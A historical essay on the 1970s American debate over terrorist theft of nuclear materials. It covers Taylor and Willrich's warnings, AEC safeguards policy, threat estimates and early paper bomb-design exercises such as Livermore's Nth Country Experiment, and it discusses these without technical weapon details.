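# The 1970s alarm over nuclear theft and extortion by terrorists

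## Nuclear materials in private hands before the alarm

Between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s, some American scientists, lawyers, officials and researchers warned that terrorists or criminals might steal plutonium or enriched uranium, build a crude nuclear bomb and use it for murder or blackmail. The best known included Theodore Taylor, a physicist who had designed nuclear weapons for the US government, Mason Willrich, a lawyer, and Brian Jenkins, who studied terrorism. Their warnings reached Congress and the press, and security at American nuclear plants became much stricter over the same years. No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear bomb, and people still disagree about what that implies about the warnings. The worry arose because, by the mid-1960s, private companies held materials that had once been a government monopoly, and no federal rule specified how they had to guard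 them.

### The materials and why they mattered

The usual ingredients of a nuclear explosive are plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form of the element that splits easily and releases energy. Enrichment plants raise that share to 3 or 4 percent for most power reactors, but this fuel can't be made into a bomb without much further enrichment. Highly enriched uranium contains far more uranium-235 and is used in weapons, naval reactors and some research reactors. Plutonium hardly exists in nature; it forms inside a reactor as the uranium fuel is used up. *Plutonium Recycle* (Speth, Tamplin and Cochran, 1974) puts the plutonium output of a typical large reactor at 200 to 250 kilograms a year.

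US law classes both plutonium and enriched uranium as "special nuclear material". The term includes the low-enriched fuel used in ordinary power stations, so totals of special nuclear material can look more alarming than they are.

Making highly enriched uranium takes an enrichment complex, and making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical separation plant. Only states had managed this, and a terrorist group could not build such plants, but it could skip this step by stealing the material. Designing a weapon depends more on knowledge and skill, and by the 1970s much of the underlying science was public. Speth and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wrote that scientists now widely saw the availability of plutonium as "the only real obstacle". They were campaigning against the government's plans and made the experts sound more united than they were,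 since how much skill a small group would need remained in dispute all decade. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of nuclear energy, accepted their main point. It told congressional auditors that people with the right expertise and resources could make a crude weapon if they had the material.

### The plutonium economy

Plutonium is very hard to steal while it is inside used reactor fuel, because the fuel is so radioactive. *Description of Safeguards Technology and Procedures*, written in 1977 for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, called the fuel "hardly an attractive target".

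Reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel, removes that protection. The industry and the AEC favoured a scheme in which a reprocessing plant would recover the plutonium and ship it to a factory, which would blend it with uranium into new fuel for power stations around the country. Willrich and Taylor, quoted by Speth and colleagues, judged the chances of theft minimal until reprocessing. After that, plutonium might go missing from any store or factory, or during any shipment.

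The AEC's chairman, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, gave the fullest account of where this was meant to lead. In *The Plutonium Economy of the Future*, a talk to plutonium specialists in Santa Fe, Seaborg (1970) forecast that plants would soon be recovering about 500 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel, and about 20,000 kilograms a year by the end of the decade. By 1990 they would be recovering 60,000 kilograms a year from the fuel of ordinary reactors. Breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume, would enter commercial use by the mid-1980s and become the main type of nuclear plant in the mid-1990s. In 2000 this fuel cycle would supply more than half of American electricity, and the plutonium fuel in existence would be worth about $18 billion. Seaborg called the long-range figures illustrations, not predictions, but they reflected the AEC's actual programme, in which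 the breeder was the highest civilian priority.

Very little of the expected plutonium industry came about. Speth and colleagues reported that no commercial reprocessing plant was running in the United States in late 1974. The first, at West Valley in New York, had closed in 1972 for repairs and expansion; a second, in Illinois, was close to a total loss because of faulty design; a third, in South Carolina, was 70 percent complete. OTA estimated that private facilities held probably less than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium in the mid-1970s. Much of the alarm was therefore about an industry that did not yet exist. The AEC concluded that there was time to work out security as the industry grew, but Speth and colleagues argued that the country should have an answer to theft before committing itself to the industry, because the large risks would arrive with the plutonium.

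### How private firms came to hold the material

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the AEC ownership of all fissionable material in the country. In 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that opened nuclear technology to private companies. The government historian J. Samuel Walker finds in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (2000) that the motive was less a shortage of energy than a fear of losing prestige to Britain and the Soviet Union in civilian nuclear power. Companies could now build reactors and handle special nuclear material under an AEC licence, though the government kept legal title to the material and leased it to them.

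Ten years later, on 26 August 1964, President Lyndon Johnson signed the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), which ended compulsory government ownership of these materials. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) called such ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The act did not change the AEC's legal powers and responsibilities for security. But according to Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, the effect of private ownership on safeguards (all the measures against theft or diversion) was not a major consideration when Congress debated the change.

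Under the 1954 Act the AEC made nuclear weapons, promoted a private nuclear industry and protected the public from that industry's hazards. Walker calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". An agency that wants companies to invest in a doubtful new business will hesitate to add to their costs, and AEC officials spoke openly of this concern. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the technology at birth.

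An outside panel that the AEC appointed in 1966 thought this conflict had at times weakened security, finding that safeguards had occasionally taken second place to the agency's other objectives. Its report appears in full in *AEC Omnibus Legislation* (1969), a hearing record of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC. The panel also judged that the AEC had generally met its obligations and that experience so far had been good, but the industry's coming growth troubled its members.

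### How much material, and where

In March 1973, 592 organisations had AEC permission to possess special nuclear material. The figure comes from *Improvements Needed in the Program for the Protection of Special Nuclear Material*, a report issued that year by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office. Of these organisations, 504 were licensees (private organisations with an AEC licence), 56 were contractors doing the AEC's own work, and 32 were both. Only 95 had to comply with the AEC's rules for protecting the material. The AEC exempted the other 497 because they held small amounts, or material that it did not regard as strategically important. They had only to take the normal health and safety precautions for radioactive substances. The AEC expected the country's annual requirement for special nuclear material to exceed a million kilograms by 1980.

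According to figures OTA published, licensees held about 8.5 million kilograms of uranium enriched to less than 5 percent at the end of 1975, and about 34,000 kilograms enriched to more than 80 percent. Over 99 percent of their uranium by weight was therefore power-station fuel, which was useless for a bomb without further enrichment, and the million kilograms in the AEC's forecast must have been mostly the same kind of fuel. Only sixteen private licensees were authorized to hold plutonium or highly enriched uranium in strategically significant quantities, and that number is a better measure than 592 of how many private companies a serious thief might have considered.

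Most of the highly enriched uranium at licensed plants still belonged to the government, which had sent it there for processing in national security programmes; commercial uses accounted for about 6 percent. OTA counted between 1,000 and 1,500 shipments a year of significant amounts of bomb-usable material, fewer than 100 of them privately owned. The theft problem of the early 1970s therefore largely concerned government material in the care of private firms and carriers, though the plutonium economy might add to it later.

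### Trusting the price

When the AEC drew up its first rules for private industry in the mid-1950s, its staff considered detailed security requirements but decided against them, because they expected companies to protect nuclear material for its value. Walker quotes the AEC official Harold Price, who told the commissioners in 1955 that the material was "more valuable than gold" and that licensees would know how to look after it, just as banks knew how to look after gold.

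The AEC charged licensees heavily for leased material they lost or damaged. Licensees also kept inventories, reported losses and filed accounts twice a year, and the law set severe penalties for theft. Contractors did not have to pay for losses, but the AEC required them to have guards, surveillance and restricted areas. The agency was treating financial liability as a substitute for physical protection, letting those who would pay for a loss decide how to prevent it.

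This idea was reasonable, and it worked up to a point. When AEC inspectors surveyed 21 of the 39 major licensed processors in the mid-1960s, nine already had security comparable to what the AEC demanded of its contractors, though no rule required it. This approach might have been good enough to protect against ordinary pilfering.

The owner of stolen nuclear material loses only its price, while the public could lose whatever a bomb made from it destroys. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company holds material worth $1 million and faces a one in a thousand chance each year of losing it all to thieves. Its expected loss is $1,000 a year, and a sensible manager will spend no more than that on removing the risk. If the theft would lead to an explosion that does $1 billion of damage, the expected loss to society is about $1 million a year, a thousand times as much, and almost none of it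 appears in the company's accounts. Even a careful, honest manager would therefore spend too little on security, because the price of the material doesn't reflect the damage it could do.

Willrich and Taylor put numbers on this comparison in a passage of their book *Nuclear Theft* that Speth and colleagues reproduce. They estimated the commercial value of weapon material used as reactor fuel at $3,000 to $15,000 a kilogram, roughly the price of black-market heroin. It might be worth hundreds of times more to a group that wanted a powerful means of destruction. Even a small nuclear explosion could wreck buildings worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars and, in a crowded district, kill tens of thousands of people. These estimates don't measure how likely a successful attack was, but the gap between the material's price and the damage it could do is so wide that the case against relying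 on price holds even if the probability was low.

A second problem with relying on a high price to make owners guard nuclear materials was that it also attracts thieves. The outside panel foresaw a world market in these materials, and perhaps a black market too, and concluded that their value "should no longer be primarily relied upon" for protection. A low price did not protect them either. Walker recounts that in 1971 the head of the AEC's safeguards division complained that the material had become so cheap that plant managers would rather lose one or two percent of it than pay to find it.

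Charging for losses also failed in practice. After inspections in 1965 found a large unexplained shortage of uranium at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, the AEC charged the company more than $1 million. The payment settled the debt, but the AEC still did not know where the uranium had gone. Bunn (2012), a specialist in nuclear security, notes in *Beyond Crises* that various authors had pointed out the mismatch between price and consequences, but that logic alone "was not sufficient to overcome complacency".

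### The alarm in outline, 1966 to 1979

Bunn describes the history of American nuclear security as long stretches of complacency broken by shocks. In the 1970s the shocks came close together.

- July 1966: The AEC, prompted by the Apollo shortage, sets up the outside panel to review its safeguards.
- March 1967: The panel calls for minimum security standards for licensees and warns of theft by terrorists or criminals.
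- July 1970: The AEC's first physical protection rules for licensees take effect.
- September 1971: An internal AEC study recommends stronger protection.
- September 1972: Palestinian gunmen attack the Israeli team at the Munich Olympics.
- 1973: The General Accounting Office criticises security at licensed plants, and the AEC tightens its rules.
- 1974: Willrich and Taylor publish *Nuclear Theft*.
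- May 1974: India explodes a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had helped to build for peaceful use.
- August 1974: The AEC, in a draft environmental statement, favours going ahead with plutonium as a commercial reactor fuel.
- October 1974: Congress votes to split the AEC, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes over civilian regulation in early 1975.
- January 1976: The NRC begins a special security review of 15 plants that hold plutonium or highly enriched uranium.
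- April 1977: President Jimmy Carter indefinitely defers commercial reprocessing and the use of plutonium as fuel.
- Late 1970s: The NRC and the new Department of Energy require plants to be able to defeat an attacking force of a stated size and skill, and begin to test them with mock attacks.
- March 1979: The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania turns public attention from theft to reactor safety.

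## Expert analysis: the case made by Taylor, Willrich and the government's own advisers

Insiders made the fullest case. Taylor had designed bombs for the government, Willrich had worked for its arms control agency, and the official warnings of 1967 and 1974 came from advisers the AEC had engaged. Taylor, Willrich and the 1967 advisers all wanted nuclear power to go ahead, but they worried that the material would be in use before there were the means to guard it. Their argument rested partly on physics and the visible state of security at nuclear plants, and partly on guesswork about what criminals and terrorists would want. Willrich and Taylor were fairly open about the guesswork.

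### Taylor's route from bombs to safeguards

Taylor described his career in a sworn statement to an NRC licensing board, the *Declaration of Dr. Theodore B. Taylor* (1983). He earned a physics degree at the California Institute of Technology in 1945, and in 1949 he joined Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs. He designed nuclear explosives there until 1956, and one of his main tasks was to make fission bombs very small and light. He then moved to General Atomic, a new division of the General Dynamics Corporation, where he helped design the TRIGA research reactor and was technical director of Project Orion, a scheme for nuclear-powered space travel. From 1964 to 1966 he was deputy director for science at the Defense Atomic Support Agency, part of the Department of Defense.

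After that he worked on keeping nuclear material out of the wrong hands. He spent two years in Vienna, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, is based, and advised the AEC and others on international safeguards. He remained a consultant to the AEC until 1970. Bunn singles him out among those inside the agency who pressed for better security and warned of nuclear terrorism.

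Taylor had been making his case within government for years before most Americans heard of it. Higinbotham reports in *A bomb designer's treatise, and his profile* (1974) that a draft of Taylor's book with Willrich circulated inside the AEC in the autumn of 1973, months before its release. That December the *New Yorker* ran John McPhee's profile of Taylor, which brought the argument to the public.

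Few people could match Taylor's authority. He had designed nuclear weapons and also a reactor of the type that universities ran, so he knew the civilian side as well. But as late as 1982 he held an active "Q" clearance, which gives access to secret information about nuclear weapons, and in the declaration he refused to say how little material a bomb might need. The public therefore had to take his word, or that of someone else with a clearance, on the most important technical question.

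### The panel of 1967

The panel the AEC appointed in July 1966 had seven members. Ralph Lumb, the chairman, ran a nuclear research centre in Buffalo, New York. Four others worked for Westinghouse, the engineering firm Bechtel, a Pennsylvania electricity company and a nuclear company in Idaho. The remaining two were a Washington lawyer and a retired partner of the accountants Price Waterhouse. None of the seven held a post in policing, intelligence or weapon design. The panel interviewed people in the AEC and in industry and visited nuclear sites. It reviewed the AEC's policies but did not check for itself how well people followed them.

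The panel's report, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later printed, is mostly about foreign governments and has little more than a paragraph on terrorists. The panel cited a forecast that the world would be producing more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a day by 1980, and feared that more countries would use it to arm themselves. It wanted safeguards to allow for the possibility that terrorist or criminal groups would secretly acquire nuclear weapons, or materials useful in them. It thought such groups were more likely to steal finished weapons or components than to take material from civilian plants, but that criminals might also seek the material if a black market developed.

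Bunn believes this was the first US government report to warn that terrorists might get hold of material and make a crude bomb. He is probably right about the date, but he reads slightly too much into the paragraph, which doesn't mention terrorists building anything. Elsewhere the panel's members considered whether somebody might collect enough material for a weapon from many small stocks. They set the idea aside because it would take so much collusion, and because they thought theft hidden within the measurement errors of large plants was a much bigger risk.

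The panel's argument about deterrence was weaker. It reasoned that fines and prison terms were essential because political and social restraints would not influence terrorists and criminals. But a longer sentence will hardly deter a group prepared to destroy part of a city. Penalties make more sense against an employee who steals for money, and the panel had found a gap in the law there. Anyone who diverted nuclear material to injure the United States or help a foreign power could face the death penalty. For any other motive, the maximum was five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, even if the material was worth millions.

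Two of the panel's conclusions held up well and reappeared in almost everything written later. The first was that no system could be foolproof against theft if nuclear energy was to be of any use. The second was that book-keeping would never be enough, because measurements in a complicated plant are uncertain and a thief could take significant amounts without the loss standing out from the normal error. The members accepted that there was no evidence of any diversion up to then, but they did not think they could infer much from this about an industry that was about to grow so fast.

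The panel's 13 recommendations were mostly administrative. It wanted the AEC and its licensees to work out minimum standards of physical protection that reflected the material's strategic importance as well as its price. The AEC would also vet everyone with access to significant quantities, review the designs of new plants, and set limits for unexplained losses, with an investigation whenever a plant exceeded them. The panel wanted one senior office to run safeguards, and a committee to involve the Justice and Defense departments, the Central Intelligence Agency and others. It recommended that Congress increase the penalties for diversion and offer rewards for information. Several recommendations concerned the IAEA, and the last was for an independent review of how the military protected the weapons and materials it received from the AEC.

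The response was slow. In September 1969, two and a half years later, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was still taking evidence on a bill to double the five-year sentence. The first physical protection rules for licensees came the following summer.

### The argument of *Nuclear Theft*

Willrich and Taylor's *Nuclear Theft* (1974) was a report to the Energy Policy Project of the Ford Foundation, a large private charity. Willrich taught law at the University of Virginia and had worked for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the mid-1960s. Higinbotham, who worked on safeguards for the AEC at Brookhaven National Laboratory, said Willrich had since written or edited most of the books on safeguards published in the United States. He called *Nuclear Theft* the reference work for anybody joining the controversy.

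The two authors did not number their claims, but the argument comes to this:

1. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium will spread through private industry in very large amounts.
2. A small group that got hold of enough of either could make a nuclear weapon.
3. Some groups might want to.
4. Existing safeguards would not reliably stop them.
5. Much better safeguards are possible, at a cost that the industry can afford.

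The conclusion is that the country should build the better safeguards urgently, before the material begins to flow in bulk.

Speth, Tamplin and Cochran's *The Plutonium Decision* (1974) quotes passages in which Willrich and Taylor traced the spread of material through each stage of the industry. They argued that reprocessing would create a risk of theft even if nobody used the plutonium as fuel, and that using it as fuel would extend the risk, to some degree, to power stations.

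Willrich and Taylor relied on Taylor's experience and published science for their account of how a weapon could be made, and whether they were right about the skill required became the subject of a long dispute. They thought it very unlikely that a criminal group could make its own nuclear material, so it would have to steal the material or buy it on the black market. They also took seriously a cruder use of plutonium, scattering it as a poison. They admitted that they could not decide whether the overall risk from this was greater or smaller than the risk from a bomb.

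They complained that the AEC had put most of its safeguards effort into measuring and accounting for nuclear material, which may reveal a theft after it has happened but does little to prevent one. It had spent much less on guards or advanced physical security. Detecting a theft only sets off an attempt to recover the material, which might fail. Willrich and Taylor wrote that so much material was already unaccounted for in American industry that nobody could now give complete assurance against a bomb threat based on some past, undetected theft.

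### Who might steal, and why

Willrich and Taylor spent most of a chapter on the possible thieves. They considered five kinds of person or group, and asked what would attract each to theft and what obstacles each would face.

| Possible thief | What the theft might offer | What might limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A person acting alone | Money from a sale, a ransom or blackmail | Needs authorised access to the material, so is probably an employee of a plant or carrier |
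| A criminal group | Profit; a way to keep the police at bay | May shun goods with revolutionary uses; a big theft could bring a crackdown on all its business |
| A terrorist group | A much greater capacity for violence and threats | Is exposed to swift government action between the theft and the completion of a weapon |
| Managers of a nuclear company | A way to cover earlier losses, or slightly higher profits | Would need a conspiracy within the plant; independent customers make it harder to falsify the accounts |
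| A faction within a government | Power in a coup or civil war; a nuclear arsenal as an accomplished fact | Negligible in the United States, but substantial in countries where force often decides who governs |

The most immediate of these risks, at least for theft by one person, came from the industry's own staff. Fences and gates do little to stop people who are allowed inside, and an employee might also know how to handle the material safely and how to misuse it.

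The authors argued both sides of whether organised crime would steal nuclear material and left the matter open. The profits might tempt many gangs, but organised crime depends on corrupt officials and an indifferent public, and it could lose both after a nuclear theft. A bomb would also be of little use in deterring the police, since the gang would have to be willing to kill people indiscriminately and would probably not survive the crisis as an organisation.

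Willrich and Taylor were surer about terrorists. Terrorist groups were becoming more skilled, forming links across borders and copying each other's tactics. If that continued, it seemed to them "only a question of time" before one of these groups exploited nuclear fuel for coercion. That phrase does not commit them to any date. It would apply both to an event with a constant 1 percent chance each year, which has an even chance of happening within about 69 years, and to one with a hundredth of that annual chance, which has an even chance of happening within about 6,900 years.

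A black market in nuclear material, which did not yet exist, would connect the different kinds of thief. An employee could steal material without knowing how to build a weapon, and a terrorist group on another continent could buy it without going near a plant. A few successful thefts would make such a market more likely, and the market would then encourage more thefts. Clarence Larson, a former AEC commissioner whom Speth and colleagues quote, feared that growth would be extremely rapid once it began. Willrich and Taylor questioned whether the market could ever become stable enough to be a major threat, and thought a major theft might well push governments everywhere to close it down.

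A blackmailer did not need a bomb. Anyone could telephone a threat, and if a thief could prove that he had some nuclear material, the authorities would find it hard to dismiss his claim to have a weapon. Willrich and Taylor reasoned that a government that paid in response to every credible threat would get more of them. If it paid several times and never recovered a device, it might decide the threats were hoaxes and refuse the next demand, which might be backed by a real bomb. This part of the argument depends only on officials being unsure whether a threat is real, so it holds whether or not a small group can build a working weapon.

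### The remedies and what they would cost

Willrich and Taylor wanted a safeguards system that would, first of all, prevent theft, and would also detect it, recover stolen material and respond to nuclear threats. They wanted some of the barriers and alarms to be visible, to discourage the casual thief and reassure the public. Every employee should know the risks, his duties and the penalties. The material that was easiest to turn into a weapon should get the strictest protection, with less for ordinary power-station fuel and less again for natural uranium. The government had published very little about how it would recover stolen material or answer a threat, and they thought that potential thieves, above all, must believe it had planned for both.

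They believed companies would not do all this voluntarily, because a company would consider only its own losses from a theft. The government therefore had to require the rest by law.

According to Higinbotham, Willrich and Taylor expected the cost of safeguards to be modest if planning began at once. He agreed, and thought that good safeguards would raise the price of electricity far less than the recent jump in oil prices had. His view of the cost was plausible, and he knew the technology, though his laboratory also supported the AEC's safeguards work.

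Others objected that money was the wrong measure. In *Policing Plutonium*, Ayres (1975) pointed out that most discussions of safeguards dealt with their practicality, cost and effectiveness, and less often with how they would affect civil liberties. Tamplin and Cochran (1976), both on the staff of the Natural Resources Defense Council, took up the point before a House subcommittee. In *NRDC Statement Before the Subcommittee on Energy and the Environment*, they predicted security clearances and yearly psychological tests for nuclear workers, files on suspected groups and, after a theft, searches without warrants. They also predicted that nuclear plants would become "armed camps", and they doubted that a plutonium economy was compatible with civil liberties.

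The two men were campaigning against plutonium fuel, so it suited them to describe adequate security as intolerable. But Willrich and Taylor had themselves conceded that controls on people would restrict human freedom, though they wrote that the danger might justify this. Whether better safeguards were acceptable therefore depended on whether one counted lost freedom as well as expense, and Taylor's work as a weapons designer gave him no special authority on that question.

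### How much risk to accept

No practical system could eliminate the risk, so someone had to decide how much was acceptable. Willrich and Taylor tried to define that level and, to their credit, explained why they failed. They started from a provisional aim, "effective assurance" against nuclear violence with material stolen from the power industry, but could not define either the assurance or the violence precisely. Nuclear violence could mean anything from a hoax, which nobody can prevent, to an unannounced explosion in a city. Even perfect security at American power plants could not rule out the explosion, because terrorists might smuggle in a bomb from abroad.

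They then considered whether the public might come to accept some level of nuclear risk, as it had accepted the risks of travel, and decided that the comparison failed. Americans put up with more than 50,000 deaths a year in car accidents and largely left experts to decide how safe aircraft and trains should be. But a traveller can understand a crash that kills one person or a hundred, can look up how often crashes happen, and can stay at home. An act of nuclear violence might kill tens of thousands and would happen seldom or, with luck, never, which left "no basis for weighing the probabilities".

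If experts could not set the acceptable level of risk, the public had to consent to it in some way, and the public had not yet had the chance. Congress had never held public hearings on this risk, and most of its members knew as little about it as the voters did. Willrich and Taylor left it to political leaders to decide how often, if ever, the country should tolerate the destruction of a large area somewhere in the world, whether once a year or once in fifty years. They proposed only that the country use the best available technology and institutions and keep the risk "as low as practicable".

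That rule was weak because it didn't specify how much protection was enough, so a company could claim that two guards met it while a critic demanded two hundred. Tamplin and Cochran complained that people who promised to keep the risk acceptably low never said how low that was, and urged the congressmen to ask how many thefts, credible threats and illicit explosions per decade would be acceptable. The point was fair, but a figure would have been little use when nobody could tell whether a given system achieved it.

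Eight years after the book, Taylor proposed a testable standard for security. The University of California at Los Angeles had asked for a licence to keep highly enriched uranium for its research reactor, and he was advising the NRC to refuse. Taylor declared that security would be adequate only if people who knew how thefts are done could not describe a plan that a jury of experts thought had a reasonable chance of working. Experts can apply this standard to a particular site by judging whether a competent attempt would succeed, without estimating how likely a theft is. They still have to decide how many thieves to assume, and how well armed.

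By then he also had less faith in guarding the material. He wanted an international ban on highly enriched uranium except in extraordinary circumstances, and he doubted that any crucial university research needed it.

### The Rosenbaum report

The Special Safeguards Study, dated 29 April 1974, gave the AEC a sharper warning. It became known as the Rosenbaum report after David Rosenbaum, who co-wrote it. The AEC had just strengthened its rules, but Rosenbaum and his colleagues said they were still inadequate and called for immediate steps to "greatly strengthen" the protection of special nuclear material.

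They gave two reasons, in a passage that Speth and colleagues quote. First, the danger was growing quickly because terrorist groups around the world had improved their professional skills, intelligence networks, finances and weapons. Second, the regulations against theft were much less stringent than those against accidents, even though an illicit nuclear weapon could do more harm to the public than the radiation from a power plant accident. The second reason was a good argument to make to an agency that already spent great effort on reactor safety. However, it compares only how bad the two events would be, and a regulator also needs to know how likely they are.

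Rosenbaum and his co-authors also proposed that nuclear plants should have to be prepared for a "maximum credible threat" of 15 highly trained attackers, three of whom might be plant employees. This was more useful than a general call for vigilance, since one can ask whether any particular plant could hold off such a force.

The number of attackers to plan for was itself a matter of opinion. Tamplin and Cochran obtained the draft summary of a study in which the NRC examined the same question less than two years later. Its staff had reviewed 19 earlier studies and interviewed analysts from the FBI, the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the police in nine sessions. They estimated six to eight outside attackers, very likely no more than 12, and two or three employees acting together. For the future plutonium industry, the NRC was considering several levels of threat as a basis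 for its rules, the lowest being three outsiders or a single employee. A plant that was safe under one of these assumptions might be defenseless under another. Even a correct figure would not help anyone judge whether an attack would happen.

That summer, as Speth and colleagues point out, the AEC conceded in its draft environmental statement on plutonium fuel that existing safeguards would not fully keep the risk of theft small once the new industry was running. It listed possible improvements, including building fuel factories next to reprocessing plants to reduce transport, heavier shipping containers, stronger buildings, security clearances for staff, a federal guard force and plutonium made deliberately harder to handle. But it proposed to go ahead with plutonium fuel while it worked on these improvements.

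### What the experts knew and what they judged

By the end of 1974, the best supported claim in the argument was that existing protection was weak. The General Accounting Office had called for improvements after its 1973 audit, two sets of AEC advisers had found the arrangements inadequate, and the AEC had now admitted that they would not be enough in the future.

The claim that a small group could make a weapon rested on real but partly secret expertise. Higinbotham respected Taylor as an ingenious designer of bombs and thought he had "pretty well" disposed of the opposing view. Still, an outstanding designer may be a poor judge of what beginners would find hard. Willrich and Taylor also relied here on assertion rather than evidence when they wrote that it was difficult to imagine a determined terrorist group failing to acquire the capability once it had the material.

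The predicted spread of plutonium through industry depended on whether the government would allow plutonium fuel, which it had not yet decided. Rejecting the fuel would remove the largest part of the predicted danger, but not the risk from material already in circulation.

Higinbotham saw the most room for disagreement on the remaining question, motive. He called it one of those "frustrating social questions where history is no guide". He thought everyone would agree that the likelihood was pretty small and that the consequences could be very serious. Willrich and Taylor had good reasons for thinking that some group might want a bomb. But it is much easier to show that a motive is conceivable than to show that anyone has it, and researchers such as Jenkins were only beginning to study whether anyone did.

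None of this can yield a probability, and more expertise of the same kind would not have helped much. For terrorists to carry out a nuclear attack, a group has to make a serious attempt, the theft has to succeed, and the weapon has to work. The probability of an attack is the probability of the first event multiplied by that of each later one, given that the earlier ones have happened. To use invented figures, experts might put the yearly chance of a serious attempt between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, and the chances of a successful theft and of a working weapon each between 1 in 2 and 1 in 50. None of these ranges looks absurd, but multiplied together they give a yearly chance of an attack anywhere between 1 in 40 and 1 in 2.5 million.

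Engineers face similar chains when they study reactor accidents, but thieves, unlike valves, can adapt. They choose the weakest plant, learn from each other and give up if the guards look too strong, so the links in the chain depend on one another and on what the government does. Publicity could also make an attack less likely by prompting better locks, or more likely by giving somebody the idea, and nobody in 1974 could say which effect was larger.

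The case for better safeguards didn't depend on knowing the probability of an explosion, as long as the safeguards were cheap. A precaution is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by more than its yearly cost divided by the damage. If, to use two more invented figures, safeguards cost $10 million a year and an explosion would do $10 billion of damage, they need to lower the yearly chance by only 1 in 1,000. People who put the chance at 1 in 40 or 1 in 400 can therefore all support the spending. Someone who puts it at 1 in 2.5 million can't, and the expert analysis of the time wasn't strong enough to prove that person wrong.

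## Design exercises and the dispute over whether a small group could build a bomb

Taylor may have been a poor judge of what beginners would find hard, but asking beginners to try could test this part of the argument. The Livermore weapons laboratory in California had already done so in secret in the 1960s, and a television programme and several students did so openly in the mid-1970s. All of them worked on paper and without official secrets. Their results are good evidence that secrecy would not stop capable people from designing a nuclear weapon, but much weaker evidence that a small group could build one, which was the point in dispute.

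### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth country with nuclear weapons in 1960, American analysts began to worry about how many more would follow, which they called the "Nth country problem". In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, as Livermore's parent body was then called, began an experiment to find out how hard the design work would be for such a country. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), it tested whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources alone.

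Much of what is publicly known about what happened next comes from government documents that the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has collected and published. The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. They were asked to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield which, in small numbers, would give a small nation some influence in foreign affairs. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They still needed security clearances, because the law treated any weapon design they produced as secret from the moment it existed.

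The laboratory required the physicists and their supervising committee to communicate only in writing, so that no expert could give away an answer with a surprised expression. Without this rule, a sceptic could have attributed the result to months of unintended coaching by some of the best weapon designers in the world.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but Dobson and Selden did not finish their final draft until December 1966, after nearly three years and about three person-years of effort. The experiment ended with a hypothetical test in April 1967. The two men learned whether their weapon would have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran designer there, told them that it "would have made a pretty impressive bang", comparable to the one at Hiroshima. Dobson recalled this decades later, but his account fits the record from the time.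 When Robert Fulton of the State Department invited colleagues to a briefing on the experiment, he described the result as a workable design.

Outsiders can't check the verdict, because government reviewers removed the main conclusions and nearly all the technical content before releasing the documents. Nobody built the weapon, so the laboratory had to rely on calculation and experience. But it had designed many weapons of its own, so its opinion is about as good as one can be without a test.

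### From a small country to a small group

The experiment was about governments, so it is only indirect evidence about terrorists. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank thought not. The three were new to weapons, but the laboratory hired physicists selectively, especially recent PhDs, and estimated that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

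They also assumed that a state backed them, with resources a terrorist group would not have. Their imaginary country had laboratories and factories that could make several weapons a year, and several hundred people to produce its plutonium.

Other features of the experiment made the task harder than a terrorist's would be. A group that had stolen its material would not need the several hundred people or a weapon good enough to impress a foreign army, since an unreliable weapon with a much smaller yield could still kill a great many people. The physicists had also picked a demanding type of weapon partly because they found it the more interesting problem. In a critique of the experiment, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain called this a logical choice for a scientist but pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results. The three years are therefore a poor guide to how long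 a terrorist group would need, which could be shorter or longer.

Selden went on to work on weapons and became chief scientist of the US Air Force. Asked after the attacks of September 2001 whether terrorists could build a nuclear bomb, he said it was "certainly possible" for a group with great technical skill and a lot of resources. Few of the groups that worried people in the 1970s clearly had both.

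### The student designs

Frank could tell people without clearances only that the physicists in the experiment had used unclassified sources and had succeeded. The exercises most Americans heard about came later and were much less careful.

The first design exercise to make news was in *The Plutonium Connection*, a film that John Angier wrote and produced for the public television science series NOVA, which first broadcast it on 9 March 1975. To examine Taylor's warning, the film-makers had a 20-year-old undergraduate try to design a bomb from unclassified information.

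The station's summary begins with the claim that it is "easy to build an atom bomb", although the student had only designed one. A university library's catalogue entry for Angier's film describes the student as having developed a bomb from "readily available" materials, though plutonium was not readily available. Neither description names a weapons expert who judged the design, and without such a judgement a design is worth little as evidence. A person who knows some physics can draw something that looks like a bomb to a television audience, and most viewers cannot tell whether it would work.

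John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, set out to prove Taylor's point. He had read McPhee's account of Taylor for a seminar on arms control, which Harold Feiveson taught with the physicist Freeman Dyson. By his own account Phillips was a below-average student, and he reasoned that if he could design a workable bomb on paper, almost any intelligent person could. Dyson agreed to supervise him on the condition that he would give Phillips no classified information.

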